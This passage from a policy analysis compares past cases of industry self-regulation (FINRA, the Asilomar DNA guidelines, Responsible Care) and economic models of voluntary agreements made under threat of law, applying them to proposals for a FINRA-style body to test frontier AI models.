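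This movement continued on November 20, 2026, when the SEC proposed taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of trades that the exchanges and FINRA now run jointly. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC found the system hard to administer with 29 private owners, and its operating costs had reached nearly $250 million a year before recent cuts. The proposal illustrates how work that a government delegates can return to it, but the reasons are mostly administrative, so it is not evidence that FINRA favoured its members.

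FINRA gets its authority from the SEC and the law that makes membership compulsory. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A broker that FINRA expels generally loses the right to deal with the public. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body may not use government power without government supervision.

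### A FINRA for AI

Even Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's proposal for a FINRA-style body and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier models, Kahn reported (*A FINRA for AI*, 2026). Within a week, Claims Journal reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Officials later circulated a draft executive order for such a body, but the order stalled, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

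The comparison fits the proposed funding and governance better than the proposed path to law. The NASD operated under a statute and a federal supervisor from the start. Membership took 44 years to become compulsory, and even before then non-members faced a commercial penalty that the law allowed. A Lawfare article arguing for a supervised body makes a similar distinction, saying that the Frontier Model Forum already coordinates some risk management among the laboratories but lacks FINRA's statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

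FINRA also does a different job, mostly examining firms and their staff and disciplining them after they break a rule. Hassabis's body would eventually decide whether a new model can go on sale, which is closer to what the FDA does with drugs.

Much of the criticism of FINRA concerns regulatory capture. Its members fund it, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting brokerage firms ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said that its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA can label a high-risk firm as "restricted" to warn investors. Kahn reports that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year it had this power, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises lawyers in investment disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault, but its count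 used public records that others can check.

Capture could be worse in AI because an AI body might depend on five or six laboratories for its money, access to models and many of its qualified staff. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, few of which could seriously damage it by withholding fees or cooperation. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares company-funded testing to credit rating, where issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities. That arrangement damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from industry, but the article warns of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually shift the board's priorities.

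Supporters can reply that public agencies can fail too. The SEC received repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and failed to stop it for years. Self-regulation also brings expertise and money that the government lacks. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies, and that industry bodies will therefore do much of the governing of AI in the near term. But the ruling on FINRA's expulsions limits what a private body can do without an agency behind it. Kevin Frazier addresses this difficulty in a paper on whether an AI version of FINRA would be constitutional, introduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

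The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes a design that could reduce some of the capture problem and would make the body less like FINRA. It recommends that only neutral money pay for writing the standards, that companies' funds go to shared testing tools, and that public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations. It also recommends multi-year agreements that tie together funding and model access, so that a laboratory cannot quietly withdraw either.

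The lack of a government supervisor is harder to work around. The SEC has explicit statutory authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations and delegate powers to them. FERC also oversees NERC, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees a similar body for futures traders, although Kahn writes that only the SEC has such authority. Each agency's authority covers its own industry, and none has power over AI models. An executive order could set up a voluntary body, but Congress would almost certainly have to act before that body could keep a model off the market. The September 2026 accord also lacks a supervisor. Its signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but no agency is responsible for penalising a company that ignores its auditor.

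The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but demanded "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. The European car pledge supports his view, since its public target and deadline made its failure undeniable. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues that industry bodies can play a narrow part in AI regulation but cannot replace public oversight. The NASD's history supports this argument, because its main reforms came from Congress and the SEC.

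An essay in City Journal that favours self-regulation identifies a further obstacle, which is that the AI industry is competitive while self-regulation requires companies to collaborate. INPO's members mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share their mistakes without helping a rival. NERC's peer pressure became less effective once its members began to compete. The leading AI laboratories compete for the same customers and staff, which makes self-regulation without a law harder and strengthens the case for one.

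### Genetic engineering guidelines

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in June 1976.

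Institutions that took NIH money could lose their grants if they broke the guidelines, but companies that paid for their own research did not have to follow them. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, some of which would have extended the rules to everyone. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, new experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared, and no one had become ill. None of the bills passed, and the NIH began to relax the guidelines soon afterwards.

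Some cities went further. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, required every laboratory within its limits, including commercial ones, to follow the NIH guidelines. Nationally, companies generally followed the guidelines voluntarily, and from 1980 the NIH let them submit their projects for review.

Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, counts Asilomar among the most successful of six attempts by private actors to control a dangerous technology. He reports that a major motive for the conference was to avoid outside regulation. The scientists did avoid it, although falling estimates of the risk may have done as much as their guidelines to stop a law. They probably did not forestall a law that the public needed, since the feared accident never happened.

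Loke also concludes that governments usually step in after self-governance to codify the rules. His examples support this only if "codify" is defined loosely. The NIH guidelines, for example, were a condition of funding. After synthetic DNA companies agreed on standards for screening orders, the US health department published its own document, which was weaker than either of the industry's two standards. Loke describes his project as unpolished, and he began with only 20 leads, so "usually" is better read as an impression than a measured rate.

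Conditions on public money can still achieve a good deal, as NIST's cybersecurity framework also showed. In the 1970s, most US recombinant DNA research depended on federal grants, so the NIH could set conditions on nearly all of it without a statute. Private investors fund most frontier AI development, so a government funder has much less influence over it.

### Conditions that recur

| Case | Voluntary scheme | Trigger for change | Resulting law | What the law kept |
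|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric grid | NERC standards, from 1968 | 2003 blackout | 2005 act; enforceable from 2007 | NERC and most of its standards |
| Pipelines | Federal security guidelines, before 2021 | Colonial attack, 2021 | TSA directives, 2021 | Guidelines as a baseline for checking companies |
| European cars | Carmakers' pledge, 1998 | Expected failure to meet the 2008 target | EU regulation, 2009 | Fleet average and laboratory test |
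| Nuclear operations | INPO, from 1979 | Court ruling on training, 1990 | NRC training rule, 1993; INPO otherwise voluntary | INPO accreditation as a way to comply |
| Securities | Industry association continuing a lapsed code, from 1935 | Loss of the code's legal force | Maloney Act, 1938; compulsory membership, 1983 | Industry body that writes and enforces rules |
| Aviation | Private pilots' licences, before 1926 | Industry's request | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | Little |
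| Recombinant DNA | Research pause and Asilomar, 1974–75 | Fear of a possible hazard | No general law; NIH funding condition, 1976 | Precautions matched to risk |

The three voluntary schemes that became binding had all visibly failed. Investigators found violations of the grid standards, auditors found gaps in pipeline security, and the carmakers were on course to miss their own target. Governments did not act in any of these cases because the voluntary version had proved effective, which is what Hassabis expects to happen with AI testing. Britain's drug review did become law after working well, but ministers had planned that law from the start.

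Disasters helped bring about binding regulation in electricity and pipelines, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient. The car regulation followed a missed numerical target, and the Air Commerce Act followed lobbying by the aviation industry. The 1965 blackout led only to a voluntary scheme, and electricity did not get a law until after the larger blackout in 2003.

Voluntary standards become binding much faster when a regulator already has the legal power to require them. The TSA needed less than three weeks, whereas NERC waited years for Congress to act after first asking for binding standards. INPO is an exception. The NRC had ample power to take over INPO's inspections but chose to rely on them, presumably because they were useful and the NRC could still close a plant when they failed.

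Industry support varied too much to explain the results. Aircraft makers, investment bankers and eventually the utilities wanted a law. Carmakers and biologists both opposed one, but only the biologists avoided it. They had evidence that the danger was small, while the carmakers had no similar evidence to counter their own emissions figures.

Two of the seven industries, aviation and nuclear power, need government approval before a new aircraft design or reactor can enter service. Congress provided for aircraft certification in 1926 and for licences for private reactors in 1954, before either industry had much experience of regulating itself. Neither approval system began as a voluntary test that was later made compulsory.

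## Formal models of voluntary action under threat of law

The histories of the electric grid and the European car pledge suggest that firms volunteer because they fear a law. But these histories can't show how much a firm would do for that reason, or whether volunteering makes the law less likely. Economists have studied both questions with game theory, mostly in models of pollution. They represent the threat as p, the probability that a law passes if voluntary action fails.

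### The most a firm will accept

Much later work builds on a model that Segerson and Miceli set out in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator offers a firm an agreement to cut its pollution by some amount. If the firm refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p and does nothing with probability 1 − p. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides based on a textbook by Charles Kolstad, derives the firm's decision from this game. Let v be the cost of the agreement to the firm and L the cost of the law. Refusing costs the firm L with probability p and otherwise nothing, which averages out at p × L. A firm that wants to minimise its expected cost therefore accepts if

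v ≤ p × L

If the law would cost the firm 100, the firm will accept an agreement costing up to 20 when the law has a 0.2 chance of passing, and up to 60 when the chance is 0.6. A harsh but unlikely law can be as strong a threat as a milder, more likely one, since a 0.2 chance of losing 300 is also an expected loss of 60.

These figures are the most the firm would agree to pay, and the actual amount depends on how well each side bargains. The regulator has a limit too, because it should refuse any agreement that it expects to do less good than leaving the matter to a legislature that may not act.

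There is usually room for a deal between the two limits, because a firm that chooses its own methods can often cut pollution more cheaply than the law would let it. If voluntary cuts cost 20% less, then at p = 0.6 the firm would agree to 75% of the cuts the law would require, and from p = 0.8 upwards it would agree to all of them. An agreement also removes the uncertainty about how much the firm must cut. Deep cuts tend to cost more per unit than shallow ones, so a firm would rather make a moderate cut for sure than gamble between a deep cut and none.

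In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli show that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that leaves both sides better off. Cuts are generally larger when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed.

Agreement is harder to reach in an industry with several firms, because each would like the others to pay for the measures that would prevent a law. The European carmakers' collective pledge had this weakness.

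The regulator can also fix the threat in advance. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, consider farmers who choose their own measures against polluted runoff but face a tax if they miss a goal the regulator has already announced. The tax depends on pollution in the surrounding environment, so the regulator needn't trace it to particular farms. If everyone believes the announcement, p is effectively 1 once the farmers miss the goal. Bengio's demand for a clear roadmap from voluntary to mandatory AI testing follows a similar logic.

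### How volunteering changes the threat

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the probability of legislation, p, is fixed, and the firm can only respond to it. Other economists let the firm's behaviour change p, so the firm can try to forestall legislation by acting voluntarily.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that firms can prevent a campaign for a law by volunteering just enough that the campaign is no longer worth citizens' time and money. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens, and a campaign that was sure to win it would cost them 30. If firms voluntarily provide 70 of the benefit, the campaign would gain citizens only another 30, which is no more than it would cost. The firms deter their political opponents by making them better off without a campaign, whereas an established company usually deters a competitor by making entry less profitable.

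In this example, citizens are no worse off without the law. They get 70 from the firms, the same as they would have had left after paying for the campaign. But the amount they get depends on what a campaign would cost them. If it cost 90, the firms would need to provide only 10. The result also depends on the firms keeping their word, since otherwise citizens have to campaign anyway and get the law later.

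*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a regulator that must gather evidence and persuade legislators to pass a law. More effort raises p, the probability that the law passes, and the regulator stops when a further increase in p would not justify the effort. The law is worth less to the regulator if the firm has already improved its behavior voluntarily, so voluntary action weakens the regulator's incentive to pursue the law and lowers p.

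Suppose a law would bring society a gain of 40, and reaching a probability p that it passes costs the regulator 50p². The regulator does best with p = 0.4, where the marginal cost of raising p, 100p, equals the gain. If voluntary measures already provide 30 of that gain, the law would add only 10, and the regulator chooses p = 0.1.

Fleckinger and Glachant find that whether a firm's self-regulation benefits society depends on what the regulator does next. If the regulator goes straight to the legislature, self-regulation is beneficial, because the public keeps some protection even when the bill fails. But if the regulator negotiates an agreement first, any self-regulation is harmful, because it weakens the regulator's threat and leads to a less demanding agreement. A laboratory that adopts its own safety framework and then negotiates a testing agreement with the government would follow the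 second sequence.

That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. It still holds when the firm can lobby against the bill, but self-regulation doesn't affect welfare if the regulator can influence only how strict the law is and not whether it passes. Fleckinger and Glachant also discuss a 2003 model by Lyon and Maxwell in which the regulator tries for a law first and offers a subsidised agreement only if that fails. Self-regulation improves welfare in that model. In another variant, *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, a lobbying contest between environmentalists and polluters determines p. An agreement that benefits society always emerges there, and it is more efficient than the law.

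### The same act can forestall law or prepare it

A firm's willingness to volunteer is weak evidence of whether a law will follow, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Without a voluntary scheme, the probability of a law, p, is 0.4 and the law would cost the firm 100, so the firm's expected cost is 40. In this example, the firm pays for the scheme whether or not a law follows.

If the scheme forestalls the law by cutting its probability, p, from 0.4 to 0.1, the law's expected cost falls from 40 to 10, and the firm will pay up to 30 for the scheme. If the scheme raises p to 0.6 but halves the cost of the law from 100 to 50, the expected cost falls to 30, and the firm will still pay up to 10 even though the scheme makes the law more likely. The cost might fall because the trial reveals a cheaper way to test or because the firm helps write the rules.

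The gap between 30 and 10 narrows if work done under the scheme also counts towards complying with the law, as it does in Fleckinger and Glachant's model. The firm would then pay up to about 33 for the scheme that forestalls the law and up to 25 for the one that prepares the way for it. Laboratories should therefore be more willing to support a scheme that may become binding if they expect the tests they have already built to count under a later law.

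An extension of Fleckinger and Glachant's model can show voluntary action either forestalling a law or preparing the way for one. In their model, voluntary action reduces what a law would add, but a testing scheme might also make a law easier to pass by giving the government evidence and trained staff. If the scheme provides 10 of the possible gain of 40 and halves the regulator's costs to 25p², the remaining gain is 30 and the regulator who chose p = 0.4 now chooses p = 0.6. A scheme will tend to forestall law if it makes products much safer but adds little to the government's ability to regulate, and to prepare the way for law if it mainly builds that ability.

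### Firms that gain from a law

The analysis so far assumes that firms volunteer only to avoid the cost of a law, but some have other reasons. Innes and Sam (2008) describe Performance Track, a US environmental programme that rewarded members with less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Such rewards raise the maximum cost a firm will accept above p × L.

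Innes and Sam also note that a firm may act voluntarily to prompt tighter standards that raise its rivals' costs. Suppose a careful laboratory already does most of what a law would require, so complying would cost it only 10 more. The law would also force careless rivals to spend more, which would bring the careful laboratory 30 in extra business. The law is then worth 20 to the careful laboratory, which would pay up to 4 for a scheme that raised the law's probability, p, from 0.4 to 0.6 and nothing for one that lowered it.

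*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) goes further, with a game in which regulation can benefit every company. One company develops a general-purpose AI model, another adapts it for a particular use, and they share the profits. In some versions of the game, minimum safety standards leave both companies better off and make the technology safer. Without a law, neither can commit itself to the higher investment that would benefit both, so they would be willing to pay up to their joint gain for regulation. The game doesn't include a legislature or a voluntary stage, but its result supports Wildeford's argument that competing developers may need a law to do what they would all prefer.

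In the same model, a weak law can also make the final product less safe than it would have been with no law. When the law sets a low safety standard for the company that adapts the AI model, the general-purpose developer may invest less in safety. Halving the law's cost, as in the illustration above, could therefore be good or bad. A cheaper test that is just as accurate would be a gain, but a law could also cost less because it demands too little.

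### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists call the influence of a government's power to legislate on private rule-making the "shadow of hierarchy". Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental policy at the European level and found that the threat of legislation prompted industries to regulate themselves. The condition v ≤ p × L predicts this, since a firm with no other motive will do nothing if p is zero. Héritier and Eckert also point out that governments rely on industry in technically complex areas because industry has more expertise.

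*Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson 2018) cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches are most likely to work alongside a strong threat of regulation. But a strong threat isn't always enough. Niclas Meyer examined a failed attempt at self-regulation in Europe's intermodal transport industry, which moves freight by combinations of road, rail and water. The attempt failed, which Meyer calls "rather puzzling", even though the European Commission's threat to legislate appeared very credible and public bodies had a fairly high degree of control over the private process.

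A failure to agree is also puzzling under Segerson and Miceli's single-firm model, in which the regulator and the firm can always find an agreement. In their version with several firms, agreement can fail because each firm may wait for the others to act. Companies may also disagree about which rules to adopt, even when they all expect a law if they can't agree.

### What the models assume

The condition v ≤ p × L treats the cost of the law as a single number that the firm knows in advance. No AI developer could calculate L for a compulsory test that nobody has finished designing, and laboratories would probably disagree about it. At p = 0.4, a laboratory that expected the law to cost it 100 would accept a voluntary scheme costing up to 40, while one that expected a cost of 20 would accept at most 8. A common scheme would therefore have to be cheap, or it would lose some of its members.

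The models also depend on a credible threat of legislation. If firms believe that Congress is too divided to act, p is close to zero whatever the regulator says. Fleckinger and Glachant assume that the regulator wants what is best for society and that a firm keeps its agreements. The European carmakers did not keep their agreement, and a government that relies on AI companies for access may bargain less hard than the regulator in their model.

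The models' most important omission for Hassabis's plan is learning. He expects a voluntary stage to reveal whether a test works, but the models assume that everyone already knows what the law would achieve. Suppose the test is equally likely to work or not, and Congress would pass a law with probability 0.7 if it knew that the test worked and 0.1 if it knew that it didn't. The chance of a law is 0.4 before the trial and, on average, still 0.4 afterwards, so the trial would neither forestall nor promote law overall. But it would make Congress much more likely to require a good test than a bad one, a benefit that none of these models can measure.

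Researchers can still test several of the models' predictions. Firms should volunteer more when a law becomes more likely and cut back when the threat fades, unless they have another reason to continue. Britain's drug companies evidently had such a reason after 1968. Agreements should be rarer and weaker in industries with many firms of similar size. A firm that volunteers to forestall a law should oppose a bill that would make its practice compulsory, while one that wants to bind its rivals should support the bill.

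The effect of voluntary action on p is the hardest prediction to test, because p is a belief about an event that may never happen. Researchers have to use a proxy. Maxwell and colleagues, for example, used membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of pollution rules. Researchers also have to separate two opposing effects, because a rising threat leads firms to volunteer, and their volunteering may then reduce the threat. A simple comparison could therefore find voluntary schemes and new laws appearing together even if every scheme had made a law less likely.

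## Statistical studies and survey experiments

The formal models predict that firms volunteer more when a law looks likely, and that volunteering can then make the law less likely. Researchers have tested some of these predictions with pollution records from thousands of factories and with survey experiments. They have also studied whether firms that join a voluntary scheme behave better than firms that stay out. That comparison matters for hardening because Wildeford expects a voluntary stage to give lawmakers evidence that a practice works.

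### Responsible Care

The best-studied scheme is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures a company had to have, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. In the scheme's first decade, the association expelled no members for falling short.

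*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of hazardous chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

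Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the scheme began. From 1990 their scores also improved more slowly than those of non-members, by 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' annual improvement. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the estimated gap grew to 0.070 but was no longer statistically significant, because this method relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They call the evidence that members improved more slowly weak, but are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement.

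A before-and-after comparison supports the same conclusion. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the scheme started, while members' rose by only about 2 points. King and Lenox suggest a explanation more favorable to the scheme, that it may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined. In that case, comparing members with non-members would miss its main benefit. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

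A later study with more years of data was less favourable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the scheme.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why industry self-regulation is fragile. The whole industry suffers if it fails, so an individual firm can enjoy the better reputation without doing the work. Heavily polluting firms have the most to gain from joining, since membership makes them look like everyone else.

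These results weaken the idea that a voluntary stage automatically produces evidence for lawmakers. The codes set no target for emissions, so nobody could tell from the companies' own reports whether the codes worked. Outsiders could find out only because a law already required every large plant, member or not, to publish its emissions. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable law requires AI developers to report a common measure of danger, and there is no agreement on what that measure would be.

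The criticism had an effect on the scheme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its defenders answered that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal government report credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. The industry made these changes without a law requiring them.

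Congress authorised federal security standards for high-risk chemical plants in 2006, after members had followed the scheme's own security code for several years. It let that authority lapse in July 2023, so a voluntary practice can become compulsory and then voluntary again.

### Other environmental programmes

Responsible Care is a single scheme run by an industry association. Government programmes have done slightly better. *Reality Check* (2007), a book of case studies edited by Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, examines seven voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Most had positive results, but these were small compared with existing trends and outside forces such as higher energy prices. The book also warns that the gains may soon run out, because companies make the easiest cuts first. *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, also by Morgenstern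 and Pizer, concludes that deep reductions in pollution require mandatory programmes.

One of the seven was the US government's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies reached the second target a year early. But the government measured the cuts from 1988 and launched the programme in 1991, so some of them came before any company had volunteered. Researchers still disagree about how much of the rest the programme caused.

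Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2006), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, used confidential census data to match manufacturing plants in two federal climate programmes with similar plants outside them, and compared the two groups' spending on fuel and electricity. The programmes changed that spending by at most 10% and probably by less than 5%. However, matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, and a company whose managers already wanted to save energy would have been more likely to join.

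Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies from 1999 to 2007 that measured changes in pollution or closely related conduct. *Study* (2008), in Environmental Protection, reports their conclusion that voluntary programmes fall short of expectations. Darnall suggested that companies outside a programme may set themselves harder goals than the programme does. Because there were only nine studies, and several covered the same few programmes, the pooled result is less independent of King and Lenox's than it might seem.

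### When firms keep their promises

Averages hide the difference between firms' sincere and insincere promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) looked for conditions that distinguish the two, using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Some of these plants had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which reduces penalties for companies that do so. Short and Toffel examined whether these plants' compliance then improved.

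Plants were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Regulators do not choose at random which plants to watch, so surveillance may not explain all of the difference.

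The finding about threats complicates the models of the previous section, in which a stronger threat always makes a firm do more. A threat may get firms to sign up but do little to make them comply unless someone also inspects them. Every plant in the study already had legal duties under the Clean Air Act and a regulator able to enforce them. A voluntary AI framework with no regulator behind it lacks the condition that did most to make promises reliable, and the finding about poor compliers suggests that it would have the least effect on the laboratories of greatest concern.

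### Does a threat of law make firms volunteer?

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested this part of their theory with the same federal data on toxic releases. They compared US states in the late 1980s and early 1990s, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the background threat. They reasoned that a state with more organised environmentalists is more likely to pass a strict law. Releases fell faster in states with more members, as the theory predicts.

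The proxy is the weak point, because conservation groups could also reduce pollution without making a new law likely, by suing companies, organising boycotts or pressing local officials to enforce existing rules. The data also cover only half of the theory, since they suggest that firms act when the threat of a new law rises but do not show that the threat then falls.

### Voluntary action and support for a law

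Survey experiments can test whether hearing about a voluntary scheme changes support for regulation. The researcher randomly decides who hears about the scheme, so a difference in support between the groups must come from hearing about it or from chance.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for environmental rules. They reached the activists with help from the bird conservation society Audubon, and the survey of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, a panel of people in US local government. The proposed regulations covered six environmental issues and included outright bans. Participants learned about voluntary programmes that did much less than the regulations would, and the experiments also varied how much of the industry had joined.

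Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra explains that voluntary action may signal that companies are trying to solve the problem themselves and that burdensome rules are therefore unnecessary. He gives the example of stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply and may help keep the government from imposing a tax.

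The importance of full participation fits the record of the FDA's programmes, where low take-up seemed to make a law more likely. It counts against Hassabis's plan, which assumes that high take-up will make a law more likely.

But another pair of experiments, reported in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found nearly the opposite. When companies announced a change in their practices and a legislature then considered requiring it, the announcement could increase support for the law, although the effect depended on the respondent's politics. One possible reason is that people take companies' action on a problem as a sign that the problem is real and needs rules.

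The two results may be compatible, because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about regulation much stricter than what the companies had done, whereas the other experiments asked about a law requiring a practice companies had already adopted. A voluntary scheme could therefore raise support for a law that makes its terms compulsory while lowering support for anything stricter. For AI, voluntary testing might make it easier to pass a law that requires testing and harder to pass one that lets a regulator block a model's release. Nobody seems to have tested both effects in a single experiment.

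*Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019) tested whether offering people a milder policy reduces their support for a carbon tax. In six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein gave some participants the option of a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Support for the tax was lower among these participants, even though they could support both policies. Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax.

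The nudge was a government policy rather than a promise by companies, so the experiments support Malhotra and colleagues only by analogy. But they suggest that a testing body would probably do less to weaken support for a law if it stated plainly which dangers its tests could not detect, instead of announcing only how many models had passed.

### From opinions to legislatures

None of these experiments involved a legislature deciding on a bill. Participants read a short description and answered immediately, so the results cannot show whether the effect lasts for months or persists after a scandal. Most real voters never hear of a voluntary scheme, and those who do also hear from its critics. A shift in opinion matters even less if few people vote based on the issue.

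Public opinion may also have little effect on when a law passes. Disputes over other parts of the energy bill delayed binding standards for the electric grid, and a survey of voters would not have predicted that.

Survey experiments also can't measure the effects of a voluntary scheme once it is running. Researchers can tell participants that companies have promised to test their products, but they can't give a government five years of test results and trained staff, or give lobbyists a working programme to point to. These effects could be larger than the effect on public opinion, and they could make binding regulation more or less likely. Experiments on officials can show whether they react like voters, but not how they would act when facing party leaders, donors and a crowded calendar.

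### How often voluntary schemes harden

No published dataset seems to record what share of voluntary schemes later become law, which would be the most useful number for judging Hassabis's plan. Researchers have mostly studied why firms join and whether pollution falls, and a programme usually drops out of their data when it ends.

Environmental Protection reports more than 200 voluntary environmental programmes at the national and regional level in the United States, and even more in states and localities. This count covers a single point in time, so it leaves out programmes that had already closed or become law.

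The largest early count of AI soft law programmes is *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University. It catalogues 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, including principles, standards, codes of conduct and professional guidelines. The great majority date from 2017 to 2019, and only about three in ten mention any means of enforcement or implementation. The database records what each programme contained and who created it, but not what became of it.

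Gutierrez and Marchant completed their inventory of 634 programmes before the first company safety frameworks appeared and the European Union passed its AI Act. Later inventories do not continue their count. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) analysed 200 sets of guidelines using narrower criteria, and the OECD's online observatory lists more than 1,000 national AI policies but mixes laws and spending plans with voluntary measures. Researchers could check which of the 634 programmes have since become compulsory by law, although many state principles so general that it would be hard to tell.

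There is currently no defensible estimate of how often voluntary schemes become binding, either for AI or for industry in general. The case histories cover too few schemes and are not a random sample.

Because of the selection problem, a usable dataset would have to select programmes by how they began. It could, for example, cover every voluntary programme that a set of agencies and trade associations announced between 1970 and 2000, including those that collapsed within a year. A large sample would make the estimate much more precise. If 20 out of 200 such programmes had become law, the 95% confidence interval for the share becoming law would run from about 7% to 15%.

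The dataset would also need dates, because a young scheme that is still voluntary may yet become law. If 2% of the remaining voluntary schemes became law each year, about 10% would have done so after five years and about 64% after fifty. A single percentage that mixed old and new schemes would therefore mean very little. Medical researchers handle the same problem with survival analysis, which estimates the chance of an event in each year from the patients still under observation. For AI, the chance within the first five years matters more than the chance within fifty, since Wildeford doubts there will be decades to move from voluntary schemes to law.

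Researchers would then have to decide what counts as hardening, including whether a duty to register a product counts as much as a duty to get it approved. The answer can also depend on the year, since the chemical security rules would count as hardened in 2010 but not in 2024. Two people should code each case independently, because a determined reader can find a resemblance between almost any law and an earlier code of practice.

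The rate at which voluntary schemes become law probably also differs between countries, because a scheme that a government adopts in place of a law is less likely to become one. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that in Germany and the Netherlands voluntary programmes are the mainstay of environmental policy and replace traditional regulation, whereas Japan has used local agreements since the 1960s to supplement national law.

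Even a well-measured rate would not show whether the schemes helped cause the laws. Jennifer Nash found that US trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries that the public and the government consider unsafe or untrustworthy. Those industries are also the most likely to face new laws, with or without a code. The dataset would therefore have to record the threat of legislation before each scheme began, using signs such as pending bills or a minister's promise to legislate. It would also have to include industries that faced a similar threat but never adopted a scheme.

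## Pre-release testing of AI in the United States, 2023 to 2026

No federal law requires an AI developer to test a model for dangers before releasing it. Companies have promised such tests since 2023, and government staff have carried out some of them since 2024. In June 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary review, and by December members of Congress had proposed several ways to make review compulsory.

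### Promises to the White House

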